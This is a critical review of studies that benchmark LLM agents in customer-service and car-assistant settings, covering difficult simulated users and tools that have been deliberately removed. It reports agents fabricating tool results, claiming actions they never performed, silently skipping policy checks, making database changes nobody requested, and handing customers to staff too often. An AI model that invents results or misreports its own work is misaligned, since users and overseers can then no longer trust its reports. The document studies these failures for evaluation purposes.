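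Yang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,638 of their own dialogues, some with impatient and hostile users. No model succeeded more than 40 percent of the time overall, and nearly all did worse with difficult users than with ideal ones. The researchers wrote the users' messages in advance, so the anger is not a reaction to anything the agent did. Some users also make contradictory demands or invent details, which makes the task itself harder, so the overall decline can't be compared with the effect of temper or small talk alone.

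All these results depend on the model that plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on a set of retail tasks and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, which is more than most of the drops Shim and colleagues measured on τ-bench. Xie and colleagues found the same sensitivity with difficult customers. When they gave the instructions for their most damaging telecom customer to DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 instead of GPT-5.4, the agent's loss fell from 25 points to less than 5. Nobody knows how much the success rates Shim and colleagues reported would change if another model played the customer.

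## What the conversation records show about how agents fail

Success rates don't show which mistakes agents made, so Shim and colleagues also counted particular errors in the records of their MultiWOZ and τ-bench conversations, such as missing bookings, repeated lookups and apologies. They used these counts to explain why each kind of difficult user lowers success. The explanations are less certain than the counts because they rest on comparing averages. For example, if agents apologise more and succeed less with impatient users, the apologies may have caused the failures, or the users' outbursts may have caused both.

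### Missing and mistaken bookings

On MultiWOZ, the researchers recorded whether the agent had booked nothing, the wrong thing or more than one thing for each service the customer wanted, such as a train or a hotel. On τ-bench, they compared the agent's database changes with the answer key. The possible errors were a required change that was missing or had a wrong value, a change that was not in the key, and output in a format the program could not read. One failed conversation can contain several of these errors.

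These are the totals for all five models, from 1,780 MultiWOZ conversations and 3,140 τ-bench conversations per condition:

| Error | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: no booking | 806 | 983 | 1,361 | 981 | 1,170 |
| MultiWOZ: wrong booking | 248 | 234 | 182 | 220 | 263 |
| MultiWOZ: more than one booking | 26 | 50 | 45 | 23 | 41 |
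| τ-bench: required change missing | 1,498 | 1,579 | 1,749 | 1,564 | 1,589 |
| τ-bench: wrong value in a required change | 774 | 709 | 663 | 717 | 678 |
| τ-bench: change not in the answer key | 535 | 600 | 492 | 527 | 522 |
| τ-bench: unreadable output | 89 | 72 | 66 | 90 | 73 |

Omissions make up more than half of the errors on both benchmarks, whatever the customer is like, and all four difficult behaviours make them more common. Off-task talk has the largest effect, raising the number of missing MultiWOZ bookings by 69 percent. Wrong bookings become rarer at the same time, but this can happen without the agents being more careful, because a booking that is never made can't be wrong.

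The weakest models account for most of these totals. GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30b produced 620 of the 806 missing bookings with cooperative users. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the five, made other mistakes. When its MultiWOZ customers wandered off the subject, its missing bookings rose only from 6 to 7, but its wrong bookings rose from 22 to 34 and its double bookings from 2 to 7. On τ-bench, however, it also left out more required changes (243, up from 176).

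The τ-bench counts include some failures that are not the agent's fault. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, points out that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with more than one defensible outcome after its revisions. Since the same tasks appear in every condition, the differences between columns are more informative than the totals.

### Unavailable requests: repeated lookups and fabricated results

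To look up a tool on MultiWOZ, the agent requests a list of services, then a list of the tools for one service, then the full documentation of one tool. Everything it reads stays in its context, so it gains nothing by fetching the same page twice. Shim and colleagues counted these repeated lookups. They also counted fabricated tool results, which are outputs that the agent invents and then treats as if a tool had returned them. The first four columns of figures are averages per MultiWOZ conversation:

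| Model | Repeated lookups, cooperative | Repeated lookups, unavailable requests | Fabricated results, cooperative | Fabricated results, unavailable requests | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-235b | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.13 | −15.4 |
| Qwen3-30b | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |
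| Llama-3.1-70b | 1.29 | 1.91 | 0.002 | 0.01 | −7.8 |

Shim and colleagues plausibly interpret the repeated lookups as a search for a tool that doesn't exist. The lookups explain little of the decline in success, although Shim and colleagues call them a primary mechanism. GPT-4.1-mini repeated lookups almost 30 times as often as before, yet its drop in success is within the margin of sampling error. Qwen3-235b's success fell the most, but it hardly repeated any lookups. Llama averaged only 0.6 more repeated lookups per conversation, out of a limit of 30 steps.

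An average can hide a few conversations in which the agent made no progress and ran out of steps. With unavailable requests, Llama's failures at the step limit rose from 22 to 30 percent of runs on MultiWOZ, and even more on τ-bench, from 17 to 28 percent. On τ-bench the agent has all the documentation from the start and no lookup tools, so unavailable requests must lengthen conversations in some way other than extra lookups, perhaps just because the customer keeps asking and the agent has to keep answering.

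Shim and colleagues blame Qwen3-235b's failures on fabricated results. In a text-based loop, a model can fabricate a result by writing a search call and then writing the database's answer itself, instead of stopping so that the program can run the call. A customer might then hear about a hotel that isn't in the database, or get a reference number for a booking that doesn't exist.

Qwen3-30b's results support this explanation, since the smaller model fabricated nothing when customers made impossible requests and lost only one point. But Qwen3-235b fabricated almost as often with off-task talk (1.01 times per conversation), so impossible requests are not the only trigger. With incomplete messages, it fabricated no more than with cooperative users, yet its success rate still fell by eight points. The averages also don't show whether the conversations with fabrications were the ones that failed.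 Fabrication was largely confined to one model on one benchmark. On τ-bench, Qwen3-235b's rate rose only from 0.02 to 0.05, and neither GPT model fabricated a result on either benchmark.

An agent could also respond to a request for a window seat by calling the booking tool with an invented seat parameter. On MultiWOZ, the agents invented parameter names between 0.5 and 4.8 times per conversation even with cooperative users. When users requested something unavailable, the rate rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for the other two.

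Unnecessary changes to the database are more worrying. When customers asked for something unavailable, all five models made more τ-bench changes that were not in the answer key, 600 in total instead of 535. None of the other behaviours raised the total. Double bookings on MultiWOZ also rose, from 26 to 50. Shim and colleagues don't discuss these figures, and chance may account for part of the increases. Still, the figures suggest that agents sometimes try to satisfy an impossible request by doing something else that the customer didn't ask for.

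When the customer keeps asking for a private dining room and a Beef Wellington, the agent promises to find out and asks the customer to hold on, although it has no tool for asking a restaurant anything. It asks for patience more than a dozen times. Each message ends the agent's turn, so nothing happens while the customer waits, and the conversation breaks off without a booking. None of the counts describe this failure well, because the records would list it as a missing booking even though the agent also misled the customer throughout.

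### Off-task talk: unfinished work and lost steps

Qwen3-235b missed 59 MultiWOZ bookings when users cooperated and 189 when they talked off-task. Each of the 89 scenarios needed at least two bookings and ran four times with each type of user, so the agent should have made at least 712 bookings per type. The share it missed therefore rose from at most about 8 percent to at most about 27 percent.

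Fabrication may be part of the reason. An agent that has invented a booking confirmation may skip the real call, and the scorer then finds no booking. Shim and colleagues didn't check how often the two errors occurred together.

Other agents often ran out of steps. The table gives the percentage of MultiWOZ runs that failed at the limit of 30:

| Model | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Off-task talk | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
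|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15 | 26 | 44 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235b | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen3-30b | 20 | 22 | 35 | 31 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 22 | 30 | 38 | 35 | 33 |

With off-task talk, GPT-4.1-nano's failures at the step limit rose by 29 percentage points, but its success rate fell by only 14 points, so about half of the additional timeouts must have replaced other kinds of failure. Even with 50 steps, its success rate was only 12.6 percent. Weak agents often reach the limit in conversations they would have failed anyway.

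In a τ-bench example, a customer named James wants to exchange a bookshelf for a camera and keeps bringing up sport. The agent discusses altitude training, wearable devices and ice-cold recovery chambers at length. It says it is checking with its team about the bookshelf, although it has no team. Later it offers to order a camera for $2,714.51 and keeps promising to do so for the rest of the conversation, although the retail agent has no tool for placing new orders. The agent created this problem itself, as the talk about sport did not make James's request any harder.

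Off-task talk also led some agents to invent more parameter names. Shim and colleagues suggest that this error explains why incomplete messages do more harm on MultiWOZ than on τ-bench, where it almost never occurs. But on MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 0.52 per conversation to 1.05 with incomplete messages and 1.16 with off-task talk. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama also had nearly the same rates with off-task talk as with incomplete messages. The error therefore seems to be a general sign that an agent is losing track of the documentation, which different kinds of customer behavior can cause.

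### Do apologies cause failures?

All five agents apologised much more to impatient users. The table compares the share of the agent's messages that contained an apology with the change in its number of successes, both in percent:

| Model | MultiWOZ apologies, cooperative → impatient | MultiWOZ change in successes | τ-bench apologies, cooperative → impatient | τ-bench change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
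| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 → 14 | −2 | 2 → 12 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 16 → 36 | +13 | 6 → 21 | −27 |
| Qwen3-235b | 2 → 12 | −11 | 3 → 14 | −9 |
| Qwen3-30b | 3 → 25 | −15 | 7 → 24 | −11 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 16 → 35 | −24 | 21 → 38 | −18 |

Shim and colleagues argue that the apologies are counterproductive because each one uses up a step and delays the booking, which provokes another outburst and another apology. They suspect that the habit comes from training on human preferences, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. As evidence, they observe that losses increase from Qwen3-235b to Qwen3-30b to Llama, and that apology rates rise in the same order.

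Those three models fit the pattern, but the two GPT models don't. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano apologised more than any other model and showed no clear loss. GPT-4.1-mini apologised slightly more often than Qwen3-235b on MultiWOZ but lost only 2 percent of its successes, compared with 11 percent for Qwen3-235b. Across all five models, the correlation between apology rate and loss is about −0.1 on MultiWOZ and 0.5 on τ-bench. With only five models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

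The experiment with a higher step limit also counts against the explanation that apologies hurt performance by using up steps. Qwen3-30b's success rate with impatient users was 41.0 percent whether the limit was 30 steps or 50.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Failures and delays make the simulated customer angry, so an agent that is bad at the task has more to apologise for. When the customer sends a message containing only anger, the agent uses a step to reply whether or not it apologises. The apology therefore matters less than whether the reply also moves the task forward. In the conversation with the customer who wanted Welsh food, the agent apologised repeatedly while offering other restaurants, and it eventually booked both the table and the train.

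More recent evidence points to ordinary mistakes in carrying out the task. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customers who showed emotions such as annoyance, dread and relief, and who could end the conversation if they had had enough. A language model then classified the faults in 6,961 failed conversations from eight agents. Missing, unnecessary or badly ordered actions made up 25 to 36 percent of the faults, depending on the domain. Misunderstood requests and conversations that ended too early made up 20 to 29 percent, and wrong tool calls 14 to 27 percent. Policy breaches and poor handling of the conversation, including redundant questions and unexplained delays, made up only 4 to 10 percent. Within that group, ignoring the customer's need for reassurance always stayed below 1.7 percent.

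These proportions describe emotional customers only, so they don't show which faults the emotions caused. The judge was also a language model, from the same Qwen3 family as most of the agents. Singh and colleagues found some support for the idea that sympathy takes time, since sympathetic replies came with more follow-up questions in every group of models. But sympathy wasn't consistently related to success. Agents that showed it tended to do worse with happy customers and most did worse with frightened ones, while some did slightly better with sad ones. Simply stopping an agent from apologising might therefore help very little.

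### Hand-overs to human staff

Many customer-service agents can pass a conversation to a member of staff, and the original τ-bench gives its agents a tool for this. In a pilot study, Shim and colleagues left the tool in place and ran three models on 60 τ-bench tasks, four times each. The agents handed over this many of their 240 conversations:

| Customer | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-Chat-v3.1 |
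|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 17 | 16 | 27 |
| Unavailable requests | 58 | 39 | 78 |
| Impatient | 87 | 54 | 75 |

When GPT-4.1-mini had a tool for transferring customers to human staff, it gave up on 7 percent of cooperative customers and 36 percent of impatient ones. The researchers left the tool out of the main experiment because of this overuse. They reasoned that the results would otherwise apply only to companies with staff on call and would show little about how agents cope on their own.

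This choice is reasonable for studying how agents handle a difficult conversation, but it removes one of the largest effects observed. In the main experiment, impatience seems to barely affect GPT-4.1-mini, lowering its success rate on τ-bench from 45.5 to 45.1 percent. In the pilot, the same kind of customer led it to hand over 70 more conversations out of 240. Most of the tasks require the agent to change the database, so an agent that hands over too early fails them. A company that gives its agent a hand-over tool should expect impatient customers to cause more failed tasks and take up more staff time than the main results suggest.

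Removing the tool also produced some odd conversations. In one, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the policy does not let the agent cancel. The agent correctly refuses, and the customer asks for a supervisor. The agent replies that it can't escalate the case, which is true only because the researchers took the tool away. It keeps refusing and apologising until it has sent 25 messages, while the customer's complaints grow longer and angrier.

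Whether a hand-over would have been right depends on the company's rules. Under Sierra's original τ-bench policies, the agent must hand over when a request is beyond what it can do, and only then. It must refuse requests that the policy forbids, and an angry tone is not a reason to hand over. By this rule, most of the extra hand-overs with impatient customers were mistakes, since those customers wanted the same things as the cooperative ones. Some of the extra hand-overs with unavailable requests may have been correct, because some tasks, such as arranging a special meal, are beyond the agent's tools. Even then, the agent should first finish the work it can do and consider whether staff could help at all. Under the airline policy, for example, not even a human agent can change the number of passengers on a booking.

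*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison of two costs. If the agent is right with probability p, a mistake costs c_w and a member of staff's time costs c_ℓ, then handing over is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_ℓ

For example, if a wrong booking costs £100 to put right and a staff conversation costs £8, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of error exceeds 8 percent. To apply the rule, the agent needs an accurate estimate of that chance, but the study found that models can overestimate or underestimate their accuracy, depending on the model and the kind of task. This fits the pilot, where GLM-4.5 handed over far fewer impatient customers than GPT-4.1-mini did.

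A customer's anger does not by itself make the agent's next booking more likely to be wrong. It may still justify a hand-over if the company risks losing the customer, but timing matters. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where an algorithm passed chats to staff when it detected frustration or scepticism. By then, human help was much less effective at restoring service quality. Staff who chose to step in before the algorithm reacted could resolve problems and partly reverse the customer's frustration. The frustrated customers may also have had harder problems from the start, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

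### Model family and size

The five models fail in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help another. Qwen3-235b fabricates results, Llama fetches documentation it already has, and GPT-4.1-nano runs out of steps. Models from the same family can also fail differently. Qwen3-30b almost never fabricates a result, and GPT-4.1-mini seldom reaches the step limit.

Shim and colleagues also compared a larger and a smaller model within the GPT and Qwen families. They report that GPT-4.1-mini's relative success rate exceeds that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano by 24 to 33 points across the four behaviours, but their results vary more than this. The gap is 55 points with off-task talk on MultiWOZ (96.3 against 41.5 percent) and 8 points with unavailable requests on τ-bench. With impatient users on MultiWOZ, the smaller model scores 15 points higher. This variation is partly due to how few tasks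 GPT-4.1-nano completes.

The larger Qwen model has the higher relative success rate in five of the eight comparisons. The smaller one does better on this measure with unavailable requests on both benchmarks, and with incomplete messages on τ-bench. On MultiWOZ, when customers ask for unavailable services, the smaller model's success rate is 98 percent of what it is without such requests, compared with 80 percent for the larger model. The larger model still completes more of these tasks (62.4 percent against 47.2), so a company that wants the most bookings would choose it.

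Two models per family are too few to isolate the effect of size, because models of different sizes may also differ in their training. Singh and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 on emotional customers, all with reasoning switched on. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the success rates are in percent:

| Size of Qwen3 model | Average of ten domains | Telecom only |
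|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 24.4 | 41.4 |
| 32 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| 235 | 36.0 | 20.5 |

Larger models complete more tasks on average, but in telecom the model with 8 billion parameters succeeds twice as often as the one with 235 billion. These rates cover only conversations with emotional customers, so we can't tell from them whether a customer's mood affects larger models less or larger models are simply better at the tasks.

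## Tests that take away the tools a task needs

In Shim and colleagues' experiments, the impossible request accompanies a main request that the agent can fulfil. The traveller who asks for a window seat can still be booked on her train. Other researchers remove a tool that the main request depends on. If the traveller wants two places on the 9.15 and the agent has no booking tool, it can only tell her that it can't book them. These tests score whether the agent tells her, which a comparison of databases can't show.

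The two designs also represent different situations. Customers who ask for impossible extras want more than the company offers. When a tool is missing, the company is responsible, perhaps because its booking system is down or was never connected to the agent, and the customer's request may be entirely reasonable. An agent that handles missing tools well won't necessarily decline an impossible request for a window seat and then finish the booking.

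### Making solvable tasks impossible

Deleting a tool doesn't always make a task impossible, because another tool may do the same job. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, therefore looked for tools that every successful run had used. Their method, FeasiGen, starts from benchmark tasks with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task, and a program records the tools that each model used when it succeeded. If these sets are S₁, S₂ and S₃, and T is the full list of tools, then

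C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

T′ = T \ C

C contains the tools common to all three runs, which Cheng and colleagues call critical tools. The program removes them, and the agent under test gets only the remaining list, T′.

Suppose the list has three tools, for finding station codes, searching for trains and booking tickets. One of three models looks up the code for Cambridge, searches and books. The other two already know the code, so they only search and book. All three runs used the search and booking tools, so the program removes both. The agent under test can still look up station codes, but it can't search for trains or book tickets.

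FeasiGen produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 existing ones. Of the impossible tasks, 445 came from the Berkeley leaderboard, 300 from StableToolBench and 184 from API-Bank (two other collections of tool-use tasks), and 107 from τ-bench.

Two people who had built such agents checked 283 sampled tasks and confirmed that 268 (94.7 percent) were impossible with the remaining tools. In eight of the 15 rejected tasks, an overlapping tool was still available. In one of these, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two other rejected tasks, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. This 5 percent error rate is too low to explain most of the failures described below. However, the checkers considered only whether another tool could do the job, not whether a model could answer correctly without any tool.

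Cheng and colleagues write that they selected only tasks that all three models had completed, which would mean 107 of τ-bench's 165 tasks. But in their results, GPT-5.5 completes only 19.4 percent of the 165, or 32 tasks. The models may have had different instructions or more attempts during the selection, or the standard of success may have been looser. The checkers confirmed that 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks in their sample were impossible, so most of the 107 probably are anyway.

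### How often agents carry on

All the agents received an instruction to assess, before doing anything, whether the available tools were sufficient. If they weren't, the agent had to reply only with the word STOP and the name of what was missing. The instruction also forbade workarounds with unrelated tools and answers from the model's own knowledge. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent carries on instead of stopping. These are the rates in percent:

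| Model | Berkeley leaderboard | StableToolBench | API-Bank | τ-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8 | 13.0 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.8 | 31.0 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.8 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 67.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.0 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8 | 40.7 | 55.4 | 93.5 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.4 | 44.3 | 48.9 | 99.1 | 55.4 |
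| Qwen3.5-122B | 38.4 | 47.7 | 59.2 | 86.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.8 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 91.6 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.7 | 68.7 | 79.9 | 97.2 | 73.9 |

Even the best model missed almost a quarter of the impossible tasks after being explicitly warned that some tasks might be impossible. An agent given no instructions about missing tools might well do worse, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

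The rates on τ-bench range from 25 to 99 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that its long chains of dependent steps make the missing tool harder to notice. For example, an agent can look up the customer and the order before it needs that tool. The scoring may also affect the rates, because Sierra's policy requires the agent to hand over to a human in such cases. If the hand-over tool was still available, an agent that used it correctly would have counted as carrying on, unless its final message also said that a tool was missing.

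Agents that carried on usually answered without the tool. Cheng and colleagues read 100 such cases, and in 91 of them the agent went straight to a final answer. They describe these as tasks correctly completed despite the missing tools, and suspect that the models had memorised the answers from public benchmarks. However, their counts of correct completions match the false continue rates exactly. For GPT-5.5 on the Berkeley tasks, the count is 106 out of 445, or 23.8 percent. The counts therefore seem to include every case in which the agent carried on, whether its answer was right or wrong.

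An answer without a tool may be right and useful for some requests, such as a calculation, but for a train booking it would be a false confirmation. The false continue rate counts both as the same error, so it overstates the harm in some tasks.

Continuing also costs more. GPT-5.5 used an average of 1,300 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) when it stopped and 6,000 when it continued until the task failed. Across the nine models, continuing cost between 2.3 and 5.0 times as much as stopping. The averages for stopping and continuing come from different tasks, and the agents probably stopped on the more obviously impossible ones, so stopping may save less on a difficult task.

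Larger models were not always better at stopping. Cheng and colleagues describe a steady improvement with size in the Qwen3.5 family, but the 27-billion-parameter model did better than those with 35 and 122 billion. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model carried on more often than the 70-billion one. When the larger Llama model called no tool, it refused outright in 63 to 76 percent of cases, compared with 80 to 88 percent for the smaller one, and more often offered a partial answer or a suggestion instead. Cheng and colleagues conclude that how a family is trained matters more than the size of the model.

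### Splitting the planning from the work

Some systems divide the job between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and works out which capabilities those steps need, and an executor calls the tools. Cheng and colleagues report that splitting the work this way reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6 to 17.5 percent.

Those two figures match one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, working alone and then with GPT-5.5 as its planner. Since GPT-5.5 alone carries on in only 23.5 percent of tasks, most of the improvement could come from letting a model that was already better at the decision make it. On average, the eight pairs tested carried on in 12 percent of tasks, compared with 49 percent for the nine single agents.

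The results for Qwen3.5-122B are better evidence that planning itself helps. It carried on in 57.8 percent of the tasks when working alone, but as a planner in only 4.1 percent with GPT-5.5 as the executor and 2.6 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner detects the missing tool because it has to list what the task requires before the executor acts. But they tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, where a planner that rejected nearly everything would score just as well.

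### An in-car assistant with missing parts

A false confirmation from a car assistant can do more damage than one from an assistant that books restaurants, and the driver should be watching the road instead of checking the assistant's work. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates a car assistant with 58 tools for functions including navigation, windows, climate, charging and email. The assistant must follow 19 policies, one of which allows the sunroof to open only if the sunshade is open or opening with it. Kirmayr and Stappen work at the carmaker BMW. Other researchers have since built systems to raise scores on the benchmark, such as *TRACE* (2026) and *Policy as Code* (2026).

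Of the original 240 tasks, 100 are ordinary, 50 contain an ambiguity that the agent must resolve, and 90 are impossible. Kirmayr and colleagues call the impossible ones hallucination tasks. For example, a driver might want the fastest route to Paris. To make this request impossible, they can remove the tool that finds routes, remove its destination parameter, or make it return "unknown" instead of a list of routes. A missing parameter is the same problem as the window seat. When the result is missing, the tool list looks complete and the agent discovers the gap only after calling the tool.

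The simulated driver, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, is told what is missing. It ends the conversation with a code, hidden from the agent, that records whether the agent admitted that something was missing. An agent fails if it ignores the gap, breaks a policy or makes an invalid call. Each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives the average success rate per attempt and, for the impossible tasks, the share that the agent handled correctly all three times (pass^3), in percent. Every agent except GPT-4.1, xLAM-2 and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before acting.

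| Model | Ordinary tasks | Impossible tasks | Impossible tasks, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 59 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77 | 63 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 74 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 60 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 67 | 56 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 48 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 43 | 27 |
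| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 53 | 37 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39 | 45 | 37 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 38 | 24 | 11 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent on ordinary tasks by seven points, but four others did better on impossible ones. An agent's general success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will admit that it can't do something. xLAM-2, which Salesforce fine-tuned on τ-bench conversations, did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary tasks but much worse on impossible ones. It may have learned from its training examples that there is always a tool to call. These models are older than GPT-5.5, which Cheng and colleagues tested, so the scores probably understate what the best agents can now do.

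Kirmayr and colleagues also read failed conversations from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In about 40 percent of GPT-4.1's failures on impossible tasks, the model claimed to have done something it hadn't. In one conversation, the driver asks the assistant to open the sunroof halfway, but the tool for the sunshade is missing. GPT-4.1 calls the sunroof tool twice and replies that the sunshade is now fully open.

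GPT-5 more often said nothing about the gap, in about 70 percent of its failures. One driver asks for the air conditioning, and the policy requires the assistant to then close any window more than 20 percent open. The tool returns "unknown" for one rear window. GPT-5 closes the driver's window, turns on the air conditioning and doesn't mention the window it couldn't check. This is a milder failure than falsely saying that a sunshade is open, because the driver did get the cool air she asked for. But it is harder for her to notice, since she can see the sunshade but has no reason to suspect that the assistant skipped a check.

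The simulated driver also makes mistakes. Kirmayr and colleagues found 22 in 450 conversations between GPT-5 and drivers with impossible requests. In eight of the 90 tasks, these mistakes were the only reason GPT-5 did not succeed in all five attempts, so the scores somewhat understate its reliability. The driver's manner (commanding, conversational or questioning) made no significant difference to the results.

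### Plans and frozen conversations

An agent may fail to mention a missing tool because it didn't notice the gap, or because it noticed and went ahead anyway. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests only planning. The agent receives a request and a list of tools and writes a complete plan, which nobody executes. The researchers made each of 100 solvable tasks impossible in four ways, including removing a critical tool and making the requirements contradictory.

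When the requirements contradicted each other, each of the 12 models refused 60 to 80 percent of the tasks. When a tool was missing, the rates ranged from 2 to 75 percent. GPT-5 refused 75 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16 percent and Qwen3VL-30B 2 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72 percent of the contradictory tasks, so it could refuse but seldom did when a tool was missing. With 100 tasks per rate, the margin of error is at most ten points either way, far less than these differences. Sun and colleagues rewrote each request to insist on the tool they had removed, which may have made the test harder, because a model that follows instructions closely might put the tool in its plan.

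In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze agents' work just before a critical decision and asked various models for the next action. When the goal was unreachable, for instance because a form lacked the field the task required, the models acted on something they had made up in 35 to 65 percent of cases. The rate was 27 to 50 percent when someone asked a question the agent had no information to answer. In one case, a colleague asked about a plan to delete some code repositories, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks", though nothing it had seen supported that figure.

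OpenAI's o4-mini did the scoring, and its scores matched those of human judges on 76 percent of a sample, so the exact rates are uncertain. The scoring has a useful middle category for agents that neither invent anything nor report the problem, such as one that keeps searching for the missing field. Such an agent wastes time without misleading anyone, but it would be counted as carrying on in FeasiGen.

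### Does reasoning make agents more honest about their limits?

Some models let the developer switch off the reasoning they write before they act. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that models detect a missing tool less often when they reason first.

In one test, each request needs one of 296 tools, but the model isn't given that tool. In one version, the model has no tools, and the user might ask it to find a restaurant's address with a named tool. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the answers and counts one as a hallucination if the model being tested claims to have the missing tool, invents a result, uses the irrelevant tool or simply answers the question.

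The largest effect came from training. Yin and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on tasks that need tools. One copy had to reason before each call and the other had to call tools directly. The hallucination rates are in percent, and the last column is a score for solvable tool tasks:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Irrelevant tool | Score on solvable tasks |
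|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Training on mathematics problems, without tools, also raised the hallucination rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning itself. That may be right, but the copy that reasoned also learned much more from the training, as its score on solvable tasks shows. It may invent tools because it learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward.

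Switching reasoning on in a finished model is a different test, because the training stays the same. Three of the studies did this. The table gives each model's failure rate on impossible tasks in percent, as each study defines failure:

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, no tool | Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Yin and colleagues, no tool | Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 8.8 |
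| Yin and colleagues, irrelevant tool | Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, irrelevant tool | Qwen3-32B | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| FeasiGen | Qwen3.5-35B | 75.7 | 61.1 |
| FeasiGen | Qwen3.5-122B | 72.4 | 57.8 |
| FeasiGen | Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 44.7 |
| CAR-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 44 |

In the tests by Yin and colleagues, reasoning made all four rates worse, but only Qwen3-8B's increase with an irrelevant tool is clearly larger than chance would explain. Without any tool, that model's rate rose from 4.1 to 5.4 percent, or four more answers out of 296. Yin and colleagues also compared larger models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot with versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions did worse every time, usually by 2 to 9 points, so a small general effect is likely.

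In FeasiGen, by contrast, reasoning helped two of the three models detect impossible tasks. The largest model got worse, almost entirely on StableToolBench, although the paper's introduction says that reasoning consistently improves detection. With reasoning on, this model tended to suggest external services that the user could try, whereas with reasoning off it briefly said that it had no such tool. A customer might find the suggestion more helpful, and it may not mislead her at all, but an agent fails the test if it never says that the tool is missing. Yin and colleagues' judge would probably accept the same reply, because the agent doesn't claim to have the tool or make up a result.

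The instructions may explain more of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues told the models to check the tool list first and gave them an approved way to stop. A reasoning model can use its reasoning to carry out that check. The instructions in the irrelevant-tool test explained how to call functions until the model had an answer, but not what to do if no function fit. A reasoning model may then use the extra effort to find some way of answering. The results from MIRAGE-Bench also suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the situation. DeepSeek's reasoning model invented things less often than its ordinary chat model when a goal was unreachable (35 against 60 percent) but more often when someone asked a question it couldn't answer (43 against 27 percent). Zhang and colleagues could not finish evaluating either model because some of the cases were too long for the models.

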